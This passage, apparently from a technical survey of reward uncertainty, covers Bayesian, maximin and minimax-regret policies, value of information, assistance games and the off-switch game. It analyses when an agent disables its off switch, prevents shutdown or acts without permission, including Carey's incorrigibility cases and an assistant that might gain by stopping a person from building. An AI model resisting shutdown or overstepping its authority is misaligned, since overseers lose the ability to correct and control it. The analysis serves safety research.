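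Without discounting, the rewards for progress add up to the distance gained, whatever the route, so reaching the goal is worth 8√2, or about 11.3. An agent that maximises the mean reward goes around the zones if it can. If every route passed through them, it would accept up to ten steps inside them rather than stay at the start.

For any fixed policy, drawing a candidate reward function gives the same expected score as averaging the candidates, but the scores are noisier. A step into a zone incurs a penalty of 10 with probability 1/9 and no penalty otherwise, so the standard deviation is about 3.1. Estimating the average penalty with a standard error of 0.1 would take nearly 1,000 such steps, whereas the mean reward gives it exactly after one. Drawing candidates is still useful when there are too many to average, and drawing several at a time reduces the noise. But the agent must not find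 out which candidate was drawn. If it could remember a penalty in a zone and change its route, it would be solving a different problem, in which it can learn about the reward function.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared the two methods on a point that could move freely and a car that had to steer. Both methods achieved the maximum possible total reward with the point, but neither reliably got the car to the goal. The averaging method learned slightly faster on both tasks, and they thought lower variance was the likely reason. Averaging had already turned the car task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so its failure there is more likely due to the learning method or the difficulty of steering than to uncertain rewards.

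The paper's full set of candidates also includes nine that add 10 for a step into a zone instead of subtracting it. If all eighteen are equally likely, the mean reward for entering any zone is zero. The agent therefore drives straight through the zones, although each step inside one has a 1 in 18 chance of losing 10. It would do the same if the reward and penalty were 10,000. For the expected-value experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues gave positive probability only to the nine negative candidates, and this prior made the zones worth avoiding.

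### Uncertainty without caution

An agent that maximises expected value makes the same choices as one that is certain the true reward is R̄. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their lava robot plan for the worst sampled weights instead. A robot that maximised expected reward would have treated lava as harmless if its prior for the weight on lava had been symmetric around zero.

Maximising average reward does not lead the agent to divide its effort among the candidate reward functions. Suppose an owner wants either tea (51 per cent probability) or coffee (49 per cent), and each cup of the right drink is worth 1 point. The agent makes only tea for as long as it runs. It would make a compromise drink only if that drink had a higher average score than tea, for example 0.6 points under both candidates.

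In a short post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) argues that an agent that is unsure of its goals, but expects no observation to change its probabilities, simply maximises the weighted average of the possible utility functions, however widely those probabilities are spread. An agent that expects to learn more may have a reason to hold back until it does, and the post attributes the common intuition that uncertain agents act conservatively to this prospect of learning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but did not think that this alone made the approach bad. Shah wrote that maximising expected utility would seem fine if the prior included the true utility function and the agent interpreted the evidence correctly, even though the agent would prevent people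 from shutting it down. Shah's objection was that both conditions are hard to meet.

A Bayesian can also reply that the act-or-wait agent is reckless only because its possible loss is small. If acting under R2 would be a disaster, the payoff should be −1,000 instead of −1. At p = 1/2, the mean reward for acting then falls from 4.5 to −495, and the agent waits. On this view, anyone who wants a more careful agent must believe that the candidate reward functions omit or understate some loss, and should correct them.

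The *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives the general argument for this reply. An agent whose probabilities captured all the available information about its goals would already expect its proxy to overestimate the true value of some actions. Maximising expected utility would then, as far as the agent's knowledge allowed, avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise it.

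In practice, however, the agent's behaviour can depend on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose R1 and R2 have their original payoffs and are equally likely, but a third candidate, R3, has probability q and gives a reward of −1,000 for acting. The mean reward for acting is then 4.5(1 − q) − 1000q, which is positive when q is below about 0.45 per cent. The agent will act if its designer puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 but wait if the designer puts it at 1 in 100, although either chance might be described as very unlikely. If the loss were a million, the cut-off would be about 1 in 220,000.

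An equally likely candidate with an equally large gain can also make the agent less cautious. For example, a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 1,000 cancel out in the mean, so the agent goes back to acting. A designer could add a terrible candidate to make the agent careful, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on the size of an invented loss.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart*, doubts that a broad prior solves the problem. Demski asks why it would be safe to optimise a weighted mixture of nearly right functions if it is unsafe to optimise one of them, since the mixture is also only nearly right. Giving the true function a reasonable weight is not enough, because the weight sets the rate at which the agent trades that function off against the others but does not reserve any resources for it.

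Suppose every candidate reward function is scaled from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. An outcome that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on all the others has a mean of w, while an outcome that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others has a mean of 1 − w. If w is below 1/2, the agent prefers the second outcome and so may score 0 on the true function. If w is above 1/2 and some outcome scores 1 on the true function, the agent's chosen outcome must score at least (2w − 1)/w on it, which is only 1/3 when w = 0.6.

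This is a worst case, and Demski expects the problem to be less severe in practice, because plausible candidates fit the same evidence and so should agree about a lot. In the comments, another participant argued that a plan with a high average would probably score well under many of them. Demski replied that the candidates agree mostly about familiar situations. A powerful optimiser looks for higher scores in unfamiliar ones, where the candidates differ more, and very low scores from a few candidates may be outweighed in the average. The *AISC team report* raises a related problem. Designers often have little data about the true value of the actions that look best, so the agent has to rely on its prior about how trustworthy the proxy is.

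Shah and Demski therefore disagree less than it may seem. If the probabilities are right, maximising average reward follows from the usual axioms of decision theory, and Demski does not claim that it is wrong. The question is whether anyone can supply probabilities good enough for the extreme actions a strong optimiser will consider.

### Averaging a few learned models

Developers who train several reward models on human judgements often average their scores, but a handful of models is only a crude approximation of a full posterior. Suppose that R3, the candidate with the loss of 1,000, has a probability of 1 per cent, which is enough to make the agent wait. Five independent draws from the posterior would include R3 only about 5 per cent of the time, so their average would usually leave out that loss.

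Even if some models give an action a low score, high scores from the rest can outweigh it. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give the example of a suspect answer from a language model that eight reward models rate highly and two rate as bad. If the eight gave it 8 points and the two gave it 0, its average of 6.4 would beat a sound answer that all ten rated 6. Hahami and colleagues describe averaging as the risk-neutral limit of a family of more pessimistic rules, because it ignores the disagreement between models.

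Averaging does reduce errors that the models make independently, but it leaves the errors they share. Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of an average over K models then has variance

σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ]

With ρ = 1/2, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more can't bring it below 0.5σ². Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, and Hahami and colleagues cite work in which Eisenstein and colleagues found common failure modes in such ensembles. An agent that searches for the highest average score tends to find answers on which the shared error is large and positive.

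How much harm this does depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising a measure is more likely to work against the true goal when the gap between them has a long-tailed distribution (one where extreme values are relatively common). Averaging offers limited protection against such errors. If one model in ten overrates an answer by 100 points, the average still rises by 10, which may be more than the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

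Averaging reward models cannot restore something of value that all of them leave out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which value is the sum of happiness and beauty, which compete for limited resources. The world starts with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, and the best possible total is about 6.6. An agent that maximises happiness alone drives beauty to zero and ends with a total of about 4.25. An agent that maximises the average of ten reward models does the same if all ten measure happiness and ignore beauty.

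## Maximising expected reward when the agent can learn what is wanted

The mean reward function determines the best policy only if the agent gets no evidence about which candidate is true. If the agent can ask its owner a question, or watch what the owner does, its later actions can depend on what it learns. The agent may then get more expected reward in total by giving up some now to learn more.

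### The belief as part of the state

To plan for this, we can treat the true reward function R as a part of the state that the agent cannot see. The full state is the pair (s, R), where s changes from step to step and R stays fixed. A decision process whose state is partly hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

The agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability b(R) to each candidate and starts out as the prior. After taking action a in state s, it makes an observation o, such as an answer from the owner, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

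b′(R) ∝ b(R) P(o | s, a, R)

Two histories that end in the same state with the same belief call for the same behaviour from then on, so the agent can forget everything else. Let W(s, b) be the highest expected discounted reward that it can get from state s with belief b. Then

W(s, b) = maxₐ { Σ b(R) R(s, a) + γ E[ W(s′, b′) ] }

where the sum runs over the candidates and the expectation covers the next state and the observation. The first term is the mean reward under the current belief. The second depends on what the agent will know one step later, so an action can be worth taking for the evidence it brings. Nobody has to program a separate drive to explore.

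### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected reward of the best decision made with the evidence, minus the expected reward of the best decision made without it. In the act-or-wait example, suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely. Without evidence, the agent acts, for an expected reward of 4.5. If the owner first reveals which candidate is true, the agent acts under R1 for a reward of 10 and waits under R2 for a reward of 0, which averages 5. The value of the information is therefore 0.5.

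If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 1, an agent without evidence waits and gets 0. With the answer it again averages 5, so the answer is now worth 5. For a gain g and a loss l, the general formula is

value of a perfect answer = min { p g, (1 − p) l }

Learning what is wanted can help an agent that would otherwise have acted to avoid a loss, and one that would otherwise have waited to collect a gain. Making the loss a thousand times larger makes this information only ten times more valuable, because the agent could always have avoided the loss by waiting.

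Free information never has a negative expected value for an agent that chooses the best action for its belief. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument. Each action's expected reward is a linear function of the belief, so the reward of the best action is the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex. In the example, this maximum is 0 until p reaches 1/11 and then rises along the line 11p − 1. The belief after an answer equals, on average, the belief before it, so convexity implies that the expected reward of acting after the answer is at least that of acting without it. The argument assumes that the question changes only what the agent knows, not the available actions or their payoffs.

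An unreliable answer can be worth nothing. Suppose the owner answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. With the original payoffs, a "no" lowers the probability of R1 from 50 to 10 per cent, which is still above 1/11, so the agent acts either way. With the loss of 1,000, even an answer that is right 99 per cent of the time is useless. After a "yes", the 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 slightly outweighs the 99 per cent chance of gaining 10, so the agent always waits.

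An answer is worth more if the same choice comes up at every step. With γ = 0.9 and the original payoffs, a perfect answer at the start raises the total by 0.5 × 10 = 5, so asking seems worthwhile even if it reduces reward by 2. But if the owner's reaction to a tidied desk would also reveal the true candidate, the agent can tidy once and see. Asking then improves only the first step, by 0.5, which is less than the 2 lost by asking. With the loss of 1,000, a trial would reduce reward by 495 on average, so the agent asks.

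### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, the owner is a second player, where so far the owner has only been a source of answers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that encodes the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the assistant knows only the distribution it is drawn from. Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL.

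If we hold the person's policy fixed, the assistant updates its belief using the person's actions as observations, and its best response solves a POMDP. If both policies can vary, the person may also choose an action partly to inform the assistant.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action directly, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the off switch. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, the robot's incentive to wait is

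Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max { E[U], 0 }

A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. In that case,

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

Δ is again the value of a perfect answer, so it is 0.5 or 5 in the two versions of the act-or-wait example. It is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is almost sure its action is good does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person will press it only if the action is bad.

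The result depends on the link between U and the person's decision. If the owner tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would halve the robot's expected reward from 4.5 to 2.25, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty about U. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a rational person, and it expects less reward if it waits for someone who might decide wrongly.

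*Human Control* (2023) proves a more general result for CIRL agents. Such an agent shuts down when it should if its observations determine the model's hidden variable, it can control whether it shuts down, the person does not request shutdown needlessly, and the agent knows what the person observes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the person's report of their preferences as a message and shows that the person has no incentive to lie to steer the robot.

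### When the agent stops deferring

People make mistakes, and a robot that defers has to accept them. This makes deferring different from asking for advice, which the robot can ignore. Suppose the owner makes the right decision with probability q under either candidate. Deferring then beats acting directly when

(1 − p) q l > p (1 − q) g

The left side is the expected loss that the owner prevents, and the right side is the expected gain that the owner blocks by mistake. At even odds with the original payoffs, q must exceed 10/11 for the robot to defer. Advice from an owner who is right 90 per cent of the time has no value to the robot, but deferring to that owner lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, so it acts without permission.

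Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the milder Boltzmann model of error, in which people rarely make serious mistakes. With β = 1, the robot's incentive to defer is about 0.37. It turns negative only when β falls below about 0.28.

They do not regard every refusal to defer as a fault. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could not judge its driving. The example is convincing because we know who the passenger is. But a robot has to infer how reliable its user is, and it may wrongly dismiss a sensible objection.

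Some apparent mistakes come from how designers collect preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who must choose between two options they cannot compare. These people may choose differently the next time, so a robot that assumes complete preferences will infer that they are error-prone and have less reason to defer to them. Designers can avoid this by letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

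Another objection is that deference fades as the robot learns. With the original payoffs and a rational owner, Δ is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so if asking reduced the payoff by 0.02, the robot would act alone. At p = 0.99, deferring is also worthwhile only if the owner is right about 999 times in 1,000, up from ten times in eleven at p = 0.5. The natural reply is that a robot with this much evidence is usually right, and checking every time would waste the owner's effort. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring and is too inefficient to be useful.

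That reply assumes that the robot's confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives cases in which a programmer's error in the set of reward functions removes the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose the robot considers only reward functions under which tidying is good, though they differ on how good. It is then certain that it should tidy, and if the owner reaches for the off switch, it can only conclude that the owner is making a mistake. Carey therefore argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module rather than of an entire prior.

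Benavoli and colleagues instead propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. Deference then no longer weakens as p approaches 1. But the agent no longer maximises an ordinary expected reward, since no finite number can represent the value of obeying, and it obeys because of the priority rule rather than because it is uncertain.

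Even a perfectly rational person who sees only part of the situation may stop a good action, so being switched off no longer proves that the action was bad. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the AI has private information, it sometimes avoids shutdown under the best joint policy. More communication never lowers the expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel.

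*Policy Alignment* supposes that the robot knows the person's utility function exactly but has very different beliefs about the world from the person's. If the robot expects a plan to do good and the person expects it to do harm, the robot carries out the plan. The post proposes that the robot should instead do what the person would want, given the person's own beliefs. One commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner would disapprove. The author replied that this depends on whether the owner has good reason to trust the AI's beliefs about lotteries. An owner who does would approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases.

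### Rewards that no evidence can identify

Sometimes an agent can't get any evidence about which actions earn reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent has two hypotheses about which is which. The two states look the same and have the same observable consequences, so no experiment can distinguish the hypotheses. If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy's expected reward and expected regret are both half a point per step, however long the agent runs. Caution doesn't help, because nothing in the example is irreversible.

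The post's remedy is to allow only reward functions that depend on observable consequences. The post proves that for every such function, some experiment gives an estimate of the current reward that is correct on average. Running the experiment may sacrifice reward. In one illustration, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look ruins the shape, so the agent must occasionally spoil a piece to find out which levers work. The remedy also works poorly for goals that outlast the agent, such as those of a robot bodyguard that should stop a bullet with its own body.

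Human behaviour leaves gaps of this kind too. *Policy Alignment* points out that no choice can show whether a person thinks an event is unlikely or cares little about what happens if it occurs. People's judgements of an AI's behaviour also depend on what they think it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) studies how to infer what people want using a model of those beliefs, and works out how much ambiguity remains and when it disappears. If no evidence can separate several candidate reward functions, the agent can do no better than average over them.

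### Why exact planning is out of reach

With n candidate reward functions, a belief is a point in a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions, and the best action can differ at each point. Planning forward from the current belief does not help much, because an agent with ten actions and ten possible observations at each step has 10²⁰ possible histories of ten steps.

Choosing the person's policy as well as the assistant's makes the problem harder. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a single exchange in which the person sees one of N goals and takes an action, and the assistant responds. If the person has M actions and the assistant has K, there are Mᴺ × Kᴹ pairs of deterministic policies. With ten goals, and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 10²⁰ pairs.

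### Planning with a learned belief

Earlier work on assistance games had mostly used about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The assistant cannot see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

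They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, and the shared reward also depends on what the person does, so the clearest early lesson was to avoid building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes the history as input and predicts which action to take, how much reward will follow, what the person will do next, and which block belongs at each position. A tree search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, and its choices become training data for the network. Because the network predicts each position separately, it has to output only 11,000 probabilities, but it cannot directly express the belief that the walls are either all wood or all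 stone.

The table gives average results over 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The builder is a network that imitates recordings of five people.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

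One adjustment to PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

An assistant also needs a good model of the person. Simulated builders trained only to earn reward worked much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions poorly. Assistants performed best when trained with simulated builders that combined imitation with planning. With one such builder, AssistanceZero reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that imitated a human expert reduced them only to 241.

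Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest, as expected of an assistant that treats corrections as evidence about the goal. The comparison did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply here because single moves are difficult to judge. Training also used the true reward, which is available for a Minecraft house but not for most things people want.

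### Asking only useful questions

A person instructing a language model can have too many possible intentions to list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few, typically five, and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR uses these scores as its belief about the person's intention. For each question it might ask, it simulates the answer that a user with each intention would give, updates the belief, and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the burden on the user of reading and answering.

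Many other methods ask the question that reduces uncertainty the most, even if that uncertainty does not affect the decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that valued only the reduction in uncertainty. Another version asked questions until it was confident enough. On ambiguous factual questions, both versions came close to REVOIR in accuracy, but with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR did.

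On a test of household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences of users for whom it had no examples. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. A policy of always asking scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR, so REVOIR's advantage over that policy was not only that it saved the user's time.

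When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, like the act-or-wait agent that tidies once and watches the reaction. The other methods needed more questions and corrections in total. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think did not have this effect. They generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

With a small model, choosing the best of 20 sampled responses gave slightly more accurate answers than REVOIR (0.564 against REVOIR's best of 0.553), but took more computation. The users in these experiments were also language models.

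Another weakness of REVOIR is that it values questions one at a time. In the act-or-wait example, a single answer that is 90 per cent reliable is worth nothing. Two such independent answers are worth 0.355, because two "no"s lower the probability of R1 to about 1 per cent and the agent then waits. If each question reduces reward by 0.1, the agent should be willing to ask both, but an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks the first.

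### Learning together over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use neither a prior nor a model of the person. In each round, the person has a goal, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward, which makes the assistant's task easier than in the settings above. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight.

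The assistant's policy gives the person a menu of responses. Each action the person can take triggers a fixed response, and the person chooses the action whose response is best for the current goal. The value of a menu is the value of its best response to each round's goal, summed over the rounds. Adding a response helps less when the menu is already good, a property called submodularity. Because of this property, efficient algorithms can find a menu nearly as good as the best one.

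Their algorithms earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

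The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical results may be much better. But it holds only if the person also follows an algorithm that changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The goals may change over time, but not in response to the players' actions.

### Reading an action as a message

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that the exact solution is easy to compute for some games. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, with two blocks left to place. Design A needs both at the side, while design B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point.

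Suppose the robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants A places a block at the side, and someone who wants B is equally likely to start with either position. If b is the prior probability of A, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this posterior is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top, the robot concludes that the design is B and places its block at the side. The person therefore cannot get A, however rational the robot takes them to be.

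The solution is for each player to reason about the other. A person who wants B and knows how the robot thinks will start on top to remove all doubt. A robot that expects this can read a block at the side as a clear request for A, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. The computation time grows only in proportion to the product of the number of goals and the two players' numbers of actions.

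The method works less well if the person is not trying to communicate. With b = 0.3, the first robot averages 1.4 points whether or not the person is signalling. The second averages 2 points with a person who signals but 1.3 with one who builds as if alone, because it misreads half of the people who want B. With b = 0.1 and a person who doesn't signal, the first robot averages 1.8 points and the second 1.1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the second robot is still preferable because it responds more to what the person does. In this example, its responsiveness lets people who want A get it, but some people who want B and give no clear signal don't get B.

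## Worst-case policies and the least favourable prior

The Bayes-optimal policy can depend on probabilities that nobody knows. The maximin and minimax-regret policies need no prior, but if the agent may randomise, each of them is also Bayes-optimal for a particular prior, which the calculation produces.

### A game between a policy and a prior

Imagine an opponent who picks a prior q over the candidate set while the agent picks a policy π, neither seeing the other's choice. The agent wants its expected value to be high, and the opponent wants it to be low:

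V(π, q) = Σ q(R) V(π, R), summed over R in C

An opponent who knew the policy could put all the probability on its worst candidate, because an average is never lower than its smallest term. The maximin policy is therefore the one that maximises the minimum of V(π, q) over all priors. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, it makes no difference who commits first:

max over π of [ min over q of V(π, q) ] = min over q of [ max over π of V(π, q) ]

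On the right-hand side, the opponent commits to a prior q first, and the agent replies with the Bayes-optimal policy for q. A prior that attains this minimum is a least favourable prior, q*.

The maximin policy guarantees some value v under every candidate reward function. The easy half of the theorem is that a Bayes-optimal agent can expect at least v under any prior, because the maximin policy also gets at least v under any average of the candidates. The harder half is that under some prior the agent can expect no more than v.

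The maximin policy is a best response to q*, because it gets at least v against every prior and no policy gets more than v against q*. Its average reward under q* is therefore exactly v. Since it gets at least v under every candidate, q* gives positive probability only to candidates under which it gets exactly v, as any others would raise the average above v.

The same argument works for regret. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write the opponent's payoff in both games as c(R) − V(π, R), where c(R) is zero for maximin and B(R), the best achievable value, for minimax regret. Since c(R) does not depend on the policy, the agent's best response to a given prior is the same in both games, but the least favourable priors can differ.

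In the act-or-wait example, the Bayes-optimal value is the larger of 0 and 11p − 1. It is lowest, at 0, for every p up to 1/11, so all these priors are least favourable for maximin. For regret, the best response to p has an expected regret of min{10p, 1 − p}. This is largest at p = 1/11, where it equals 10/11, the minimax regret found earlier. In general, the expected regret of a Bayes-optimal policy equals the value of a perfect answer, which is the agent's expected gain from learning the true reward function. The least favourable prior for regret therefore maximises this gain.

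### Why the agent must be able to randomise

The theorem holds if V is linear in each player's choice and each player's options form a closed, bounded set that contains all mixtures of its members. Occupancy measures form such a set, and V is linear in them, when the transitions are known and there are finitely many states and actions. The candidate set can be infinite as long as it is closed and bounded.

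In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) study a harder problem, in which the agent knows the rewards but must learn the transitions as it acts. They prove the theorem for a finite set of possible processes and a fixed number of steps. They leave open whether it holds for some standard infinite families of priors, and conjecture that it generally fails for agents that cannot randomise.

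Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give an example of such a failure. A planner must choose one of three options outright, and their costs depend on which of three scenarios occurs:

| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Option X has the smallest worst-case cost of any single option, 4, but no prior makes it the best choice. Tossing a coin to choose between Y and Z gives expected costs of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than X's in every scenario. A planner who minimises worst-case cost without randomising would still choose X.

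### A bandit with 21 arms

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the two criteria with a bandit problem, in which the agent picks one of 21 arms, numbered 0 to 20. There are eleven equally likely candidate reward functions. Each has a goal g, which is either 0 or an integer from 11 to 20, and picking arm a gives a reward of −(g − a)².

For any prior over the goal g, the mean reward of arm a is −Var(g) − (a − E[g])². The mean goal here is 155/11, or about 14.1. Arm 14 is closest to this mean, so it is Bayes-optimal. Its mean reward is −27.4, but its reward is −196 if the goal is 0.

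The goal furthest from any arm is always 0 or 20. Arm 10 lies halfway between them, so its worst reward, −100, is the highest that any arm can guarantee. Its mean reward is −44.1. Mixing arms would not improve the guarantee, because it would only add variance.

A prior that puts half the probability on goal 0 and half on goal 20 is least favourable. Under it, arm a has a mean reward of −100 − (a − 10)², so arm 10 is the only best response, with a mean of −100. No prior can make the agent's best mean reward lower than this, since arm 10 gets at least −100 whatever the goal. The paper's text names arm 16 as Bayes-optimal and arm 11 as maximin, but under its own definitions arm 16 averages −31.0 and arm 11 can get −121, which is worse than arm 10's guarantee.

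The minimax-regret policy is also arm 10. Every goal has an arm that hits it exactly, so the best achievable reward is always 0 and regret is minus the reward.

Nine of the eleven goals have no effect on the maximin choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a decision consists of n continuous quantities and the costs are suitably convex, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the worst-case choice. They warn that planners who adopt a worst-case rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. If we removed goal 0, the maximin agent would move from arm 10 to a coin toss between arms 15 and 16, while the Bayes-optimal agent would move only from arm 14 to arm 15 or 16.

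### Why a best response is not enough

A maximin policy is always a best response to a least favourable prior, but that prior can also have best responses that are not maximin. In the earlier example, going left earns 1 point under the first candidate reward function and going right earns 1 point under the second. If q is the probability of the first candidate, the Bayes-optimal value is the larger of q and 1 − q. This is lowest at q = 1/2, so the even prior is least favourable. Every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 under that prior, so always going left is a best response. But always going left earns nothing if the second candidate is true, while choosing by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 under either candidate.

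Eysenbach and colleagues claim that the Bayes-optimal policy for the least favourable prior is the maximin policy, and their algorithm returns a best response to the prior it finds. They rely on a theorem from a textbook by the statistician James Berger. The theorem requires the policy's average result under the prior to equal its worst result over all the candidates. Arm 10 meets this condition because both results are −100, but always going left does not. The claim holds when the prior has only one best response, because the maximin policy must then be that response.

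When several policies are best responses to the least favourable prior, a standard planner may return any of them, and at least one is always deterministic. If an algorithm estimates the probability of the first candidate as 51 per cent instead of 50, always going left becomes the only best response, and its worst case is still zero. Even a small error in estimating the least favourable prior can therefore lead to a policy with no useful guarantee.

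Buening and colleagues point out the same gap. In their test with two possible processes, two policies were both best responses to the least favourable prior. The minimax-regret policy was a mixture of the two, with the same expected regret under both processes. In tests with 16 processes, the minimax-regret policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best response to a uniform prior. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), on agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, also warns that a best response to a worst-case prior is guaranteed to be optimal only for that prior.

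One can still use a prior to check whether a policy is maximin. A policy is maximin if it is a best response to some prior and has the same value under every candidate. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) calls such policies equalising. The values need to be equal only for candidates with positive prior probability, as long as the policy does at least as well under the others. For example, arm 10 gets −100 for goals 0 and 20 but −1 for goal 11.

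An ordinary prior also gives some protection. If a policy has expected regret r, its regret under a candidate with probability p(R) is at most r/p(R), because a larger regret would by itself push the average above r. This bound is weak for improbable candidates, since regret under a candidate with probability 1 in 1,000 can be a thousand times the expected regret. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, state a more general form of the bound. To get low worst-case regret, they suggest putting extra prior weight on the worst cases instead of using a uniform prior.

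### Disasters that no policy can avoid

Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because they find maximin too conservative, as it is in the act-or-wait example, where the agent always waits.

But maximin can also make an agent reckless. Suppose acting loses 50 points under R2, and add a third candidate, R3, under which acting gives −100 and waiting gives −100.01. Every policy has its worst value under R3, so the maximin agent acts, risking a loss of 50 points under R2 to gain 0.01 points under R3. The minimax-regret agent largely ignores R3, because its regret there is at most 0.01. It acts with probability x = 1/6, which balances a regret of 10(1 − x) under R1 against 50x under R2.

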